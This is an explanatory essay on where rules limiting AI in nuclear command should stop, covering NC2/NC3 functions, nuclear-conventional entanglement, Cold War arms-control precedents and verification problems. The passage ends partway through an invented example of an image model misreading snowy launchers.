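# Where nuclear AI rules stop: separating nuclear from conventional military AI

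## Nuclear command systems, military AI and the problem of where a rule stops

Rules on nuclear AI are the pledges, laws and agreements through which governments limit what artificial intelligence may do in the command of nuclear weapons. The best known is a November 2024 statement in which the United States and China agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use these weapons. Every such rule has a scope, which is the systems, uses or actors it applies to. The scope is hard to define because armed forces do not keep separate software for nuclear war.

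An air force can use an image-recognition model that picks out trucks in satellite photographs to find supply convoys for a conventional strike. Some countries carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, and the same model, given examples of them, can find those too. Its output may then go into an intelligence report that nuclear planners read. A rule on conventional targeting plausibly covers the convoys, and a rule on nuclear command might cover the report. The missile trucks are harder to classify because the target is nuclear but the software and the strike are not.

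### NC2, NC3 and the five functions

Specialists distinguish nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC2 is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as the authority and direction that the President exercises over nuclear weapon operations through established command lines. NC3 is the equipment, networks, procedures and people used to exercise that authority, from warning satellites to the crews in missile silos. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired US Air Force general Shanahan (2025) calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means.

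US doctrine divides the work into five functions:

- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces.
- Planning: writing and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces, possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and events of interest.
- Decision-making: the review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using nuclear weapons.
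- Force direction: carrying out decisions to launch weapons, to stop an attack, or to disable or destroy weapons.

Shanahan assigns these functions to NC2, while the Defense Department's handbook lists them under NC3. Officers can work with this inconsistency, but treaty drafters have to resolve it. If "NC2" means only the exercise of authority, a rule on it leaves out most intelligence work. If it also includes situation monitoring, the rule covers much of that work. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count classified intelligence and open sources among the inputs to situation monitoring. They add that the five functions will blur together in a crisis, when leaders and operators have little time and conflicting information.

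The hardware doesn't separate nuclear from conventional systems any more cleanly. Most US NC3 systems support both kinds of mission, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The vocabulary is also American, and other nuclear-armed states arrange command differently. India, for example, has a two-tier authority with a political council under the prime minister, and China has a simpler system with less Cold War equipment to replace.

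### From a sensor to the President

A missile warning in the United States passes through four steps: surveillance, correlation, warning and assessment. During surveillance, satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars follow the missile later in its flight. Analysts and computers then correlate the sensor data with intelligence on other possibly hostile events. In the warning step, automated displays show the event while staff confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, assesses whether the information is valid and how likely it is that an attack is in progress.

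Officials look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one type of sensor cannot by itself produce a convincing false alarm. Saltini and colleagues describe this as a condition for any alert. The Defense Department makes the weaker claim that two sources "help clarify the operational situation".

The assessment then goes by emergency conference call to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Advisers brief the President on what a nuclear strike could achieve and on its diplomatic and legal implications. Using nuclear weapons requires the President's explicit authorisation, which military staff send to the forces as an encrypted and authenticated order called an emergency action message. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) adds the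 task of keeping control of whatever forces survive afterwards, which a focus on launch leaves out.

An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to reach the United States, so leaders may have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. In other crises, Shanahan points out, they would have days or weeks. This difference is relevant to AI because sensor software matters most during a missile warning, while in a slower crisis leaders rely more on intelligence reports from offices that nobody would describe as part of a launch system.

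A human makes the decision in the middle of this path, but software is already used before and after it. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that merge and characterise warning data, systems that track the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone polling the units, and programs that lay out options and consequences for commanders. Once a human has decided, other software composes the authenticated order.

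### From fixed rules to agents

Most of that software is rule-based. Engineers write the rules in advance (for example, raise an alert if a heat signal exceeds a set strength and follows a ballistic path), and the same input always gives the same output. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes missile early-warning systems as rule-based AI and notes that security planners have historically preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify.

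Predictable software can still be wrong. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko mistook sunlight on clouds for the launch of five American missiles. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report the alarm as a confirmed strike, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more.

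In machine learning, engineers supply examples instead of conditions, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples. Deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, does this especially well with images and with acoustic or electromagnetic signals. In 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the program uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. No engineer writes down the rule that such a model follows, so inspectors have to rely on testing, whereas they could once have read the code.

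Rule-based programs and most machine-learning models of this sort are built for one task, so a regulator can at least name each system's purpose. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single purpose to name. The same model drafts a memo in one office and summarises reports on Russian submarines in another, and nothing in the model marks the second job as nuclear. These models have spread quickly through the US military. A Pentagon strategy of January 2026 called for giving them to three million civilian and military staff "at all classification levels". The department later said that more than 1.3 million people had used its platform GenAI.mil, as TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports.

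An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task with many steps, with little or no human approval along the way. It might search several databases, run a program on what it finds and send someone the result. Shanahan considers agents an enormous risk to nuclear operations, and he expects that enforcing prohibitions on them will be far harder than directing them toward specific tasks. Agents also make it harder to apply any rule that is limited to named systems, because they are useful for their ability to move between systems.

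Whether AI has entered nuclear command depends partly on the definition of AI. Rule-based programs have been used there for decades, but specialists disagree about whether learning systems have been introduced at all.

### Two ways to get the boundary wrong

A boundary can be too narrow and leave out systems that shape nuclear decisions. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. That September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined open sources with secret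 signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

The story rests on four anonymous sources, and nobody can test one source's judgement that the report "almost started a war". No account of the incident mentions a nuclear order, a change in nuclear alert or an NC3 system. A rule confined to NC3 would therefore not have covered the error, which brought two nuclear-armed states close to a confrontation at sea. The second use of AI is more troubling, because a chatbot's guess formatted as a finished report looks like any other, and a nuclear planner who later received it would have no particular reason to doubt it.

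Governments have begun to study command systems outside the nuclear forces. *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a RAND study commissioned by the UK Foreign Office, describes the current balance of trends as potentially destabilising. It says that AI and better sensors can speed up and improve decisions, but that they also deepen dependence on data and can raise the risk of miscalculation in a crisis.

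Moving the boundary outward, though a natural response, makes the rule too broad. Shanahan wants leaders to examine AI in conventional platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and information networks as well as in nuclear command. These are sensible things to study, but a ban on AI in all of them would affect much of the armed forces, including the uses they value most. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues on matters such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. It would therefore lose little today under a narrow nuclear rule but a lot under a wide one.

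It is hard to establish whether states reject broad rules because of their breadth. The US State Department's first draft of a declaration on military AI asked governments to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the rule to early stages of intelligence work. Shanahan notes that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons, but he gives no reason for the change. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used the same words in a 2022 United Nations paper to describe their own policy, so at least three nuclear powers were willing to accept the phrase when it applied only to themselves.

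A wide rule is also hard to verify. In the Townhall opinion column *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology* (2026), a former US nuclear war planner dismisses code inspection as a fantasy, since anyone can copy a model, and proposes limits on things a rival can observe, such as computing power, military deployment and forbidden missions. The difficulty is real, because the satellites that count missile silos cannot show whether an analyst or a language model wrote a summary. But a threshold for computing power does not separate nuclear uses from conventional ones, and a forbidden mission may become visible only when someone carries it out.

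### Five uses that test a boundary

Five examples of AI use, some more closely tied to a nuclear launch than others, show what a proposed boundary includes and excludes.

| | Use | Function in US nuclear doctrine | Likely kind of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Software that authorises a launch | Decision-making, force direction | Any |
| (b) | A model that classifies early-warning signals | Situation monitoring | Machine learning |
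| (c) | A language model that summarises intelligence for nuclear planners | Situation monitoring, planning | General-purpose model |
| (d) | Image recognition that finds mobile missile launchers for conventional strikes | None: conventional targeting | Machine learning |
| (e) | Maintenance scheduling for missile forces | Force management | Rule-based or machine learning |

Automating launch authority, use (a), is what almost everybody means by nuclear AI. Shanahan calls it well understood and "relatively easy to proscribe". A ban would also impose no new requirement on the United States, where a launch already requires the President's explicit authorisation.

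For (b), a ban would sacrifice some safety. Agahi describes software that compares the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and software that spots a failing sensor before its data look like an attack. Either might have helped in a case like Petrov's. She also warns that a model able to detect a launch may still lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a genuine threat. Also, (b) is not purely nuclear. NORAD's Pathfinder program merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture that serves air defence in general.

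In (c), the output informs nuclear decisions, but the tool may not have been built for nuclear use. Shanahan judged the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis that feeds nuclear decisions. He proposed the modest remedy of requiring analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Work on language models for military intelligence extends beyond the United States. In December 2024, a Chinese state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on training a military language model with human, signals and satellite intelligence, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*.

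Use (d) stays outside the operating country's nuclear command system. But the other side's leaders may come to doubt that their mobile missiles would survive a first strike, and may feel pressure to use them early. Private firms already sell something close to it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Chinese company MizarVision says on its website that it can follow the whole transport process of US medium-range missiles in the Asia-Pacific "in real time". The company does not disclose its data sources, and the claim also serves as advertising.

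Use (e), software that learns from past breakdowns to predict which part of a missile will fail next, is the reverse case. It belongs to force management and is therefore part of the nuclear enterprise, where Mishra and Reiner count predictive maintenance among the established support roles for AI. A bad maintenance schedule could leave missiles out of service, which matters for deterrence, but it is hard to see how it would start a war. A rule limited to nuclear organisations would therefore cover the maintenance software but not the launcher-hunting model.

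## Arms treaties and weapons that can be nuclear or conventional, from 1972

Military hardware raised the same problem long before AI did. An air-defence radar may be able to track ballistic missiles, a bomber can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, and a cruise missile's casing hides which type of warhead is inside. From 1972, American and Soviet (later Russian) negotiators tried several ways of writing rules for such equipment. Most of these methods relied on something the other side could observe, often by satellite.

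### The ABM Treaty: a rule about testing

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming long-range missiles. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small systems each, later reduced to one, because a nationwide defence on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles. The treaty still allowed air-defence weapons, which left a gap because a country could improve missiles and radars meant for use against aircraft until they also worked against ballistic missiles.

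Article VI, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, covers missiles, launchers and radars other than anti-ballistic missile (ABM) ones. The parties agreed not to give them "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles" and not to test them "in an ABM mode". Outsiders can observe a missile test much more easily than a capability. One test could also make every radar of the same type count as an ABM radar, because the definition included any radar "of a type tested in an ABM mode".

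Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence systems, which the treaty calls national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with these systems or deliberately hide things from them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, handled ambiguous cases.

The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". A few weeks before the signing, the US delegation gave its own reading, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). It covered, for example, flying an interceptor against a target on the trajectory of a strategic missile. The two governments did not agree on a definition until 1978, in the Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement*. Under that definition, a radar was tested in an ABM mode if it tracked a strategic missile and guided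 an interceptor towards it, whether or not the interceptor hit. A missile merely crossing the view of an air-defence radar that was operating normally did not count. The parties also agreed not to test air-defence and ABM components at the same range at the same time, so that neither side could mistake one test for the other.

Early-warning radars needed a different marker, because a radar that detects an attack can also help to direct a defence. The parties could build new ones only on the edge of their territory, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the rules exempted, but conceded in 1989 that it broke the treaty. The US government could show where the radar stood and which way it faced, even though it could not have proved what the radar was for.

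### Where theatre missile defence ended

The hardest dispute came after the Soviet Union collapsed. Iraq's Scud attacks in the 1991 Gulf War had increased American interest in theatre missile defences, which protect troops and allies against shorter-range missiles. The ABM Treaty did not limit these systems, but it also did not define the line between them and the strategic defences it did limit.

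The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that the 1972 negotiators counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile, the CSS-2, with a range of 3,500 kilometres. By the 1972 standard, any defence built to stop the CSS-2 would have been an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system.

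The United States proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM weapon only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The CSS-2 reaches about that speed, while modern strategic missiles reach at least 7 kilometres per second. Russia rejected this test because an interceptor might work against its missiles even if it had never been tried against them. It wanted instead to limit the speed of the interceptor itself to 3 kilometres per second. That limit would have allowed the US Army's THAAD system, which reaches about 2.8 kilometres per second, but ruled out interceptors that the US Navy was considering, which would exceed 4 kilometres per second.

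The United States and Russia reached a compromise in 1997. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), an interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second in tests was legal, provided its targets stayed below 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres in range. The same target limits applied to faster interceptors, but each country decided for itself whether those systems complied, so there was no agreed boundary for the systems that worried Russia most. American critics thought the agreements were too restrictive. In *The Clinton Administration's Dangerous ABM Agreements*, the Heritage Foundation complained of restrictions on theatre defences "unknown in the original ABM Treaty". The agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002.

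Rules on AI involve the same choice between capability and demonstrated use. A capable general-purpose model can probably summarise intelligence for nuclear planners even if nobody has used it to do so. A rule based on capability would therefore cover nearly every such model, while one based on demonstrated use would not cover a model until someone had used it for this purpose.

### SALT II: differences made to be seen

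The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each side's long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers to a combined 2,400. Air forces also use bomber airframes as tankers and patrol aircraft, so the negotiators had to decide which to count. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (Federation of American Scientists, 1979) counted every aircraft of a heavy bomber type unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. These differences had to be visible to national technical means. The Soviet Union agreed to give its 31 tankers built on the Myasishchev bomber such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force. The negotiators exempted the submarine-hunting Tupolev-142 by name.

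They set a lower standard for distinguishing existing heavy bombers with long-range cruise missiles from those without. An externally observable difference was enough, even if it had no effect on what the aircraft could do. The US Air Force later fitted rounded fairings to the wing roots of its B-52Gs that carried cruise missiles, so that Soviet satellites could identify them. A state that wants its rival to be able to count its weapons can create a marker where none exists.

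The main dispute concerned the Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire. American critics thought it could reach the United States, at least if refuelled in the air, while Moscow insisted it was a medium-range aircraft. No visible feature of the bomber showed who was right. The negotiators left Backfire out of the treaty's count, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave assurances that his country would not give it intercontinental range or build more than 30 a year. Neither country ratified SALT II, but both honoured its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

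### The INF Treaty: a ban that ignored the warhead

Despite its name, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned delivery vehicles. It defined the missiles it covered by how they flew, where they were launched from and how far they could go. The Reagan Library's copy of the treaty (1987) describes a ground-launched ballistic missile simply as one "that is a weapon-delivery vehicle". The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the ban covered missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, but not those launched from ships or aircraft. To prevent evasion, the treaty, like the earlier ones, counted every missile of a type once a party had tested or deployed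 one for weapon delivery.

To enforce this, inspectors had to tell one missile from another, but they did not have to find out what was inside a warhead. The banned Soviet SS-20, with three warheads, looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, with one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that experts developed equipment to distinguish the two missiles by their neutron emissions.

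Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. Later disputes were about range and type. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, with a prohibited range. Russia replied that the missile's range was less than 500 kilometres. It also argued that American armed drones met the definition of a cruise missile, and that launchers at a missile-defence site in Romania could fire Tomahawks. The treaty ended in 2019.

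The negotiators avoided the question of a weapon's purpose by ignoring its warhead, but this meant both countries gave up a useful conventional weapon. The equivalent for AI would be to ban a type of model from all military work. The Pentagon is unlikely to accept that while it is spreading general-purpose models through its workforce.

### START and New START: conversion and counting

The 1991 START treaty created a separate category for heavy bombers equipped only for conventional weapons. A country could move a bomber into it by following agreed conversion procedures, which the other side could inspect. These bombers no longer counted towards the main limits, but a separate ceiling of 75 covered them together with training aircraft and retired bombers. Negotiators assigned each missile type a fixed number of warheads, whatever an individual missile carried.

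New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, replaced the fixed warhead numbers with a count of the re-entry vehicles (the casings that bring warheads down through the atmosphere) on each deployed missile. Conventional re-entry vehicles counted towards the limit of 1,550 just as nuclear ones did. This mattered because American planners were considering conventional warheads for long-range missiles, to hit distant targets within an hour. The rule removed any incentive to disguise nuclear warheads as conventional, but it could not help a Russian radar operator judge what an incoming missile carried.

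Under New START, each nuclear-capable bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry, and a bomber no longer counted once it had been converted so that it could not carry nuclear weapons. From 2018 Russia said it could not confirm that the United States had made 41 converted B-52H bombers and 56 converted submarine launch tubes incapable of nuclear use. The United States maintained that its procedures met the treaty's requirements. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and did not resume. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

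### Why some technologies are easier to limit

*Dual Use Deception* (2023), an article by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe in *International Organization*, offers a general explanation of when such agreements are possible. It studies dual-use technology, where the boundary is between civilian and military uses.

They use two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through the armed forces and the economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated.

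When a technology's uses look alike, states need more intrusive monitoring to detect cheating. When it is widely integrated, monitoring exposes secrets about other weapons and products. States can usually manage either problem alone. They may accept close inspection of a narrow technology, or rely on their own satellites for a widespread one that is easy to recognise. When both problems occur together, Vaynman and Volpe expect a "dead zone" in which any inspection good enough to catch cheating reveals too much.

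Long-range rockets illustrate the first variable. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States asked to inspect both programmes, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from open pads. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

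Satellites, by contrast, became harder to tell apart in the 1970s and more important to conventional forces and commerce. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned anti-satellite weapons. Three rounds of talks failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that the necessary inspections might disclose too much.

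Vaynman and Volpe coded 29 episodes covering 24 technologies and found strong support for the theory in 23 of the episodes. The dead zone contains only five cases: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and space technology since 1970. Only biotechnology produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Motor vehicles are weak evidence because Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt to limit them.

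They predict "insurmountable challenges" for AI. Military systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, and states will not open that code because so many other systems depend on it. This prediction goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that only support or enhance weapons, such as communications. Most AI in nuclear command would belong to that group. They say including these technologies would have made the theory look stronger, but also concede that states gain little from limiting them, which would explain the lack of treaties equally well.

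### From the civilian line to the nuclear line

The theory's mechanism applies to the nuclear-conventional boundary better than its scores do. Vaynman and Volpe rate cruise missiles as easy to distinguish, which is right for their purposes because the missiles are easy to tell apart from civilian aircraft. But nuclear and conventional cruise missiles can look identical, and many parts of the armed forces use them. Applied unchanged to this boundary, the theory would put these missiles in the dead zone and predict no agreement. The INF Treaty could still ban the ground-launched ones because it covered both kinds, which made it unnecessary to distinguish them.

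The worry about disclosure is stronger for nuclear command software. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept inspections of civilian nuclear plants because nuclear technology is isolated, so inspectors learn little about conventional forces. But most US nuclear command networks also serve conventional missions, a form of what specialists call entanglement. An inspector who examined their software would therefore also learn how the United States fights conventional wars.

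A bomber converted to conventional use carries physical evidence of the change, which software lacks. When the US Air Force removed the B-1B from the nuclear mission, technicians welded a metal sleeve into the mounting points for cruise-missile pylons and removed the cable connectors that carried arming signals to nuclear weapons. A Russian inspector could look for the sleeve, confirm that the connectors were gone, and check the aircraft's serial number against a declared list. Reversing the work would take time in a hangar, and a later inspector might notice. The inspection would reveal very little about how the United States planned to use the aircraft in a conventional war.

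Suppose the same inspector visits an intelligence centre that has just updated its image-recognition model. The update is a file of millions or billions of numbers. A hash, a short code computed from the file, would show that the file had changed since the last visit, but not what the change does. Extra training on cloudy photographs or on missile launchers would alter the numbers in either case. The inspector could run the model on test pictures and might find that it recognises launchers, but this wouldn't show how the centre uses it. To learn whether nuclear planners receive the results, the inspector would have to see the centre's data, its queries and the people it reports to, most of which concern conventional operations. The staff could also load a different file after the inspector left.

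Fujimoto and Benz argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that nothing comparable exists for AI. They say research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that experts would generally accept, although proposals for inspecting models and chips are meant to narrow the gap.

### Rules on conduct

An agreement can also restrict what states do with equipment that looks the same whatever its purpose. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies like AI, states should focus on managing behaviour. The testing clause of the ABM Treaty is a precedent, because it let a country keep its air-defence radars as long as it did not use them in a particular kind of test. A similar rule for AI, which would not require inspectors to examine the model, might forbid exercises in which software guides conventional weapons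 against stand-ins for the other side's mobile nuclear missiles.

The ABM rule worked as well as it did because missile tests are easy to see. Satellites could also observe an exercise with real aircraft and launchers, but not a simulation on a classified server, where much military AI is developed. Another weakness, which Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that states can respond to a breach only after the damage is done. This was tolerable in missile defence because years would normally pass between a forbidden test and a working nationwide system. A ban on software that authorises nuclear launches offers no comparable delay, because the first breach a rival could observe might be the launch itself.

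## Warning sensors and command networks that serve both kinds of war, from 2017

For arms-control negotiators, the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces mainly raised the question of which bombers and missiles to count under a limit. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, published a study of how this overlap could affect a conventional war already under way. Much of the study concerned satellites, radars and communication links that serve both kinds of forces.

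Specialists call this overlap entanglement, a term that also covers the exposure of nuclear systems to conventional attack. The Carnegie research is about missiles, anti-satellite weapons and hackers, but its reasoning also applies to AI. If a conventional strike can disrupt nuclear command through a shared satellite, an error in conventional military software might do so through a shared data stream.

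### Entanglement and where it comes from

*Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017) brought Russian and Chinese specialists into a debate that had been almost entirely American. A shorter paper, *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018), lists the forms that entanglement takes. Conventional weapons can increasingly threaten nuclear forces and their command systems. Some missiles, such as China's DF-26, can reportedly carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Submarines with and without nuclear weapons use the same ports. Command systems also serve both nuclear and conventional operations. For example, the United States acknowledges that its early-warning satellites and radars can warn of a nuclear strike and also trigger defences against conventional ballistic missiles.

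Much of this sharing came about because it was cheap. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a study of surveillance technology and crisis decisions, attributes the growing use of nuclear warning and communications systems in conventional operations to convenience, lower costs and flexibility. The Russian contributors to the 2017 volume say their country bases nuclear and general-purpose forces together for economic and administrative reasons, not to shield the conventional forces.

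James Acton, who edited that volume, adds that cost-cutting after the Cold War left the US nuclear command system with fewer backups. In *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019), he says this has created a growing danger of "incidental attacks", in which one country strikes a shared system to win the conventional war and weakens its opponent's nuclear command as a side effect.

### Three routes from a conventional attack to a nuclear crisis

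*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018), an article in *International Security*, sets out the theory in full. It describes three ways an incidental attack could lead to nuclear escalation that neither side wanted.

The oldest risk is crisis instability, in which a country fears losing its nuclear weapons and feels pressure to use or threaten to use them first. Russian early-warning radars also track objects in space, so they could help Russia attack American satellites. The United States might bomb the radars to protect the satellites. Russia could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces and respond by dispersing its mobile missiles or putting bombers on alert. The United States might then mistake those protective steps for preparations for a nuclear strike.

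Acton calls the second route misinterpreted warning. China or Russia might destroy American early-warning satellites to help its conventional missiles get past US defences in the region. But the satellites also support US homeland defence, so Washington might conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

The third, the damage-limitation window, comes from US war plans. If a war turned nuclear, the United States would try to destroy as many of the enemy's remaining nuclear weapons as it could. Finding mobile missiles would require good sensors and communications, and leaders who saw those systems failing might feel they had to act before they lost the chance. Acton later added a preface saying he doesn't believe such operations would work against Russia or China. He argues that leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how poor it was.

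All three depend on what leaders believe about the attacker's purpose, and the attack may provide little evidence of it. The problem is worst in cyber operations, because a defender who finds foreign code in a warning network may be unable to tell whether it is there to collect intelligence or to shut the network down.

The theory is based on these countries' weapons and doctrines and on interviews with their specialists, and no war between them has tested it. The Chinese contributors consider the risks real and growing but, because of China's policy choices, somewhat less serious than many foreign experts believe. According to the Russian contributors, the loss of warning satellites might lead Moscow to begin the launch sequence for its long-range missiles, but under standard procedures it would probably not launch them until ground radars had confirmed an attack or been destroyed.

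### Acton's remedies

NSI's *Nuclear Entanglement* (2018), a summary of one of Acton's talks, groups his remedies into those that make attacks on shared systems less likely and those that make the consequences less severe. He thinks governments should start with steps they can take alone. They could teach leaders how easily each side might misread the other, buy command systems that survive damage, and have one senior official check war plans for these risks. In the United States, he suggests the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy for this role.

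Acton's proposed agreements restrict what states may do to shared systems, so they don't require deciding which systems are nuclear. One would ban tests of anti-satellite weapons above a certain altitude, because the most important warning and communications satellites orbit very high. A rival can observe altitude, as it could the markers in the older treaties. Another would establish a norm against any cyber interference with command systems, though this norm has no comparable outward marker. Acton concedes that both proposals would be very hard to define and carry out.

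### The American systems

The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, according to Shanahan. That count excludes a much larger number of sensors, platforms and networks across the armed services that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. A rule that listed NC3 systems by name would therefore be long and still miss many of these inputs.

The list would also go out of date even if no nuclear system changed. Acton's example is the long-range hypersonic glider, a manoeuvring weapon that early-warning radars would struggle to detect. If the United States deployed conventional gliders, Russia's best means of detecting them would become its warning satellites, which may never have played a part in conventional war. In 2019 he also judged that only one American ground-based early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in England, was likely to play a significant role in defence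 against conventional ballistic missiles. Longer-range conventional missiles would give others such a role.

The Pentagon is deliberately connecting conventional and nuclear command systems. Its Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control programme (CJADC2, formerly JADC2) links sensors and commanders across the armed services. The programme lists integration with nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), where "appropriate", as a primary line of effort, as Klare and Liang point out in the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024). It is also meant to give commanders AI software that processes battlefield data and suggests possible responses.

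That does not show that the AI software will work on nuclear tasks, and the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon keep it away from them. There are also good reasons for the connection. Nuclear bombers need tankers and escorts, and a former Air Force official quoted by Klare and Liang says nuclear operations require "seamless integration of conventional and nuclear forces". But the more data the two networks exchange, the less anyone will be able to tell from a boundary around NC3 where a nuclear commander's information came from.

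Some of that information comes from Project Maven, a Pentagon team that Shanahan founded in 2017 and led, which was set up to bring AI into intelligence work. He now lists its computer-vision models, along with language models used in mission analysis, among applications that look unrelated to nuclear weapons but can amplify other influences on nuclear decisions. Maven was not built for nuclear command, so a rule based on a system's purpose would not cover it.

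### What outsiders know about Russia and China

Public evidence on Russia and China is thin. The 2018 Carnegie paper says that Russia's nuclear command system certainly has shared components, because its warning radars also track objects in space. It says only that China's system may have them. Some Chinese missile bases control both nuclear and conventional brigades, which suggests but does not confirm that some of the command equipment for the two is located together. Acton found too little public information to judge whether either country had more or fewer backup systems than before.

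Claims about AI in these systems deserve even more caution. Klare and Liang write that China, Russia and the United States are all installing AI-powered analysis and decision support in their nuclear and conventional command systems, but they name no Russian or Chinese system. Ten months later, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into NC3. They may disagree partly over what counts as direct integration. Outsiders cannot settle the rest without better access to Russian or Chinese systems.

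Russian and Chinese experts also see the problem differently from American specialists. Russian strategists tend to assume that a government would escalate only by choice. Most Chinese experts fully trust their country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and some suspect that American talk of accidental escalation is meant to discredit China's military modernisation. A proposal to limit AI in conventional systems for the sake of nuclear stability would probably meet the same suspicion.

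### From a mislabelled picture to a nuclear decision

Shanahan's 2025 article explains in general terms how a mistake in ordinary military software could influence a nuclear decision. As an invented example, suppose that during a crisis the United States uses an image-recognition model to count vehicles at a Chinese base that hosts both conventional and nuclear missile brigades. American commanders want to know whether conventional missiles are about to threaten their ships.

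1. Snow covers the base. The model has seen few snowy pictures, fails to recognise the parked launchers and reports that they have gone.
2. A program that merges reports from many sources marks the launchers as dispersed on a shared map. The map has no field for the model's confidence, so the uncertainty disappears.
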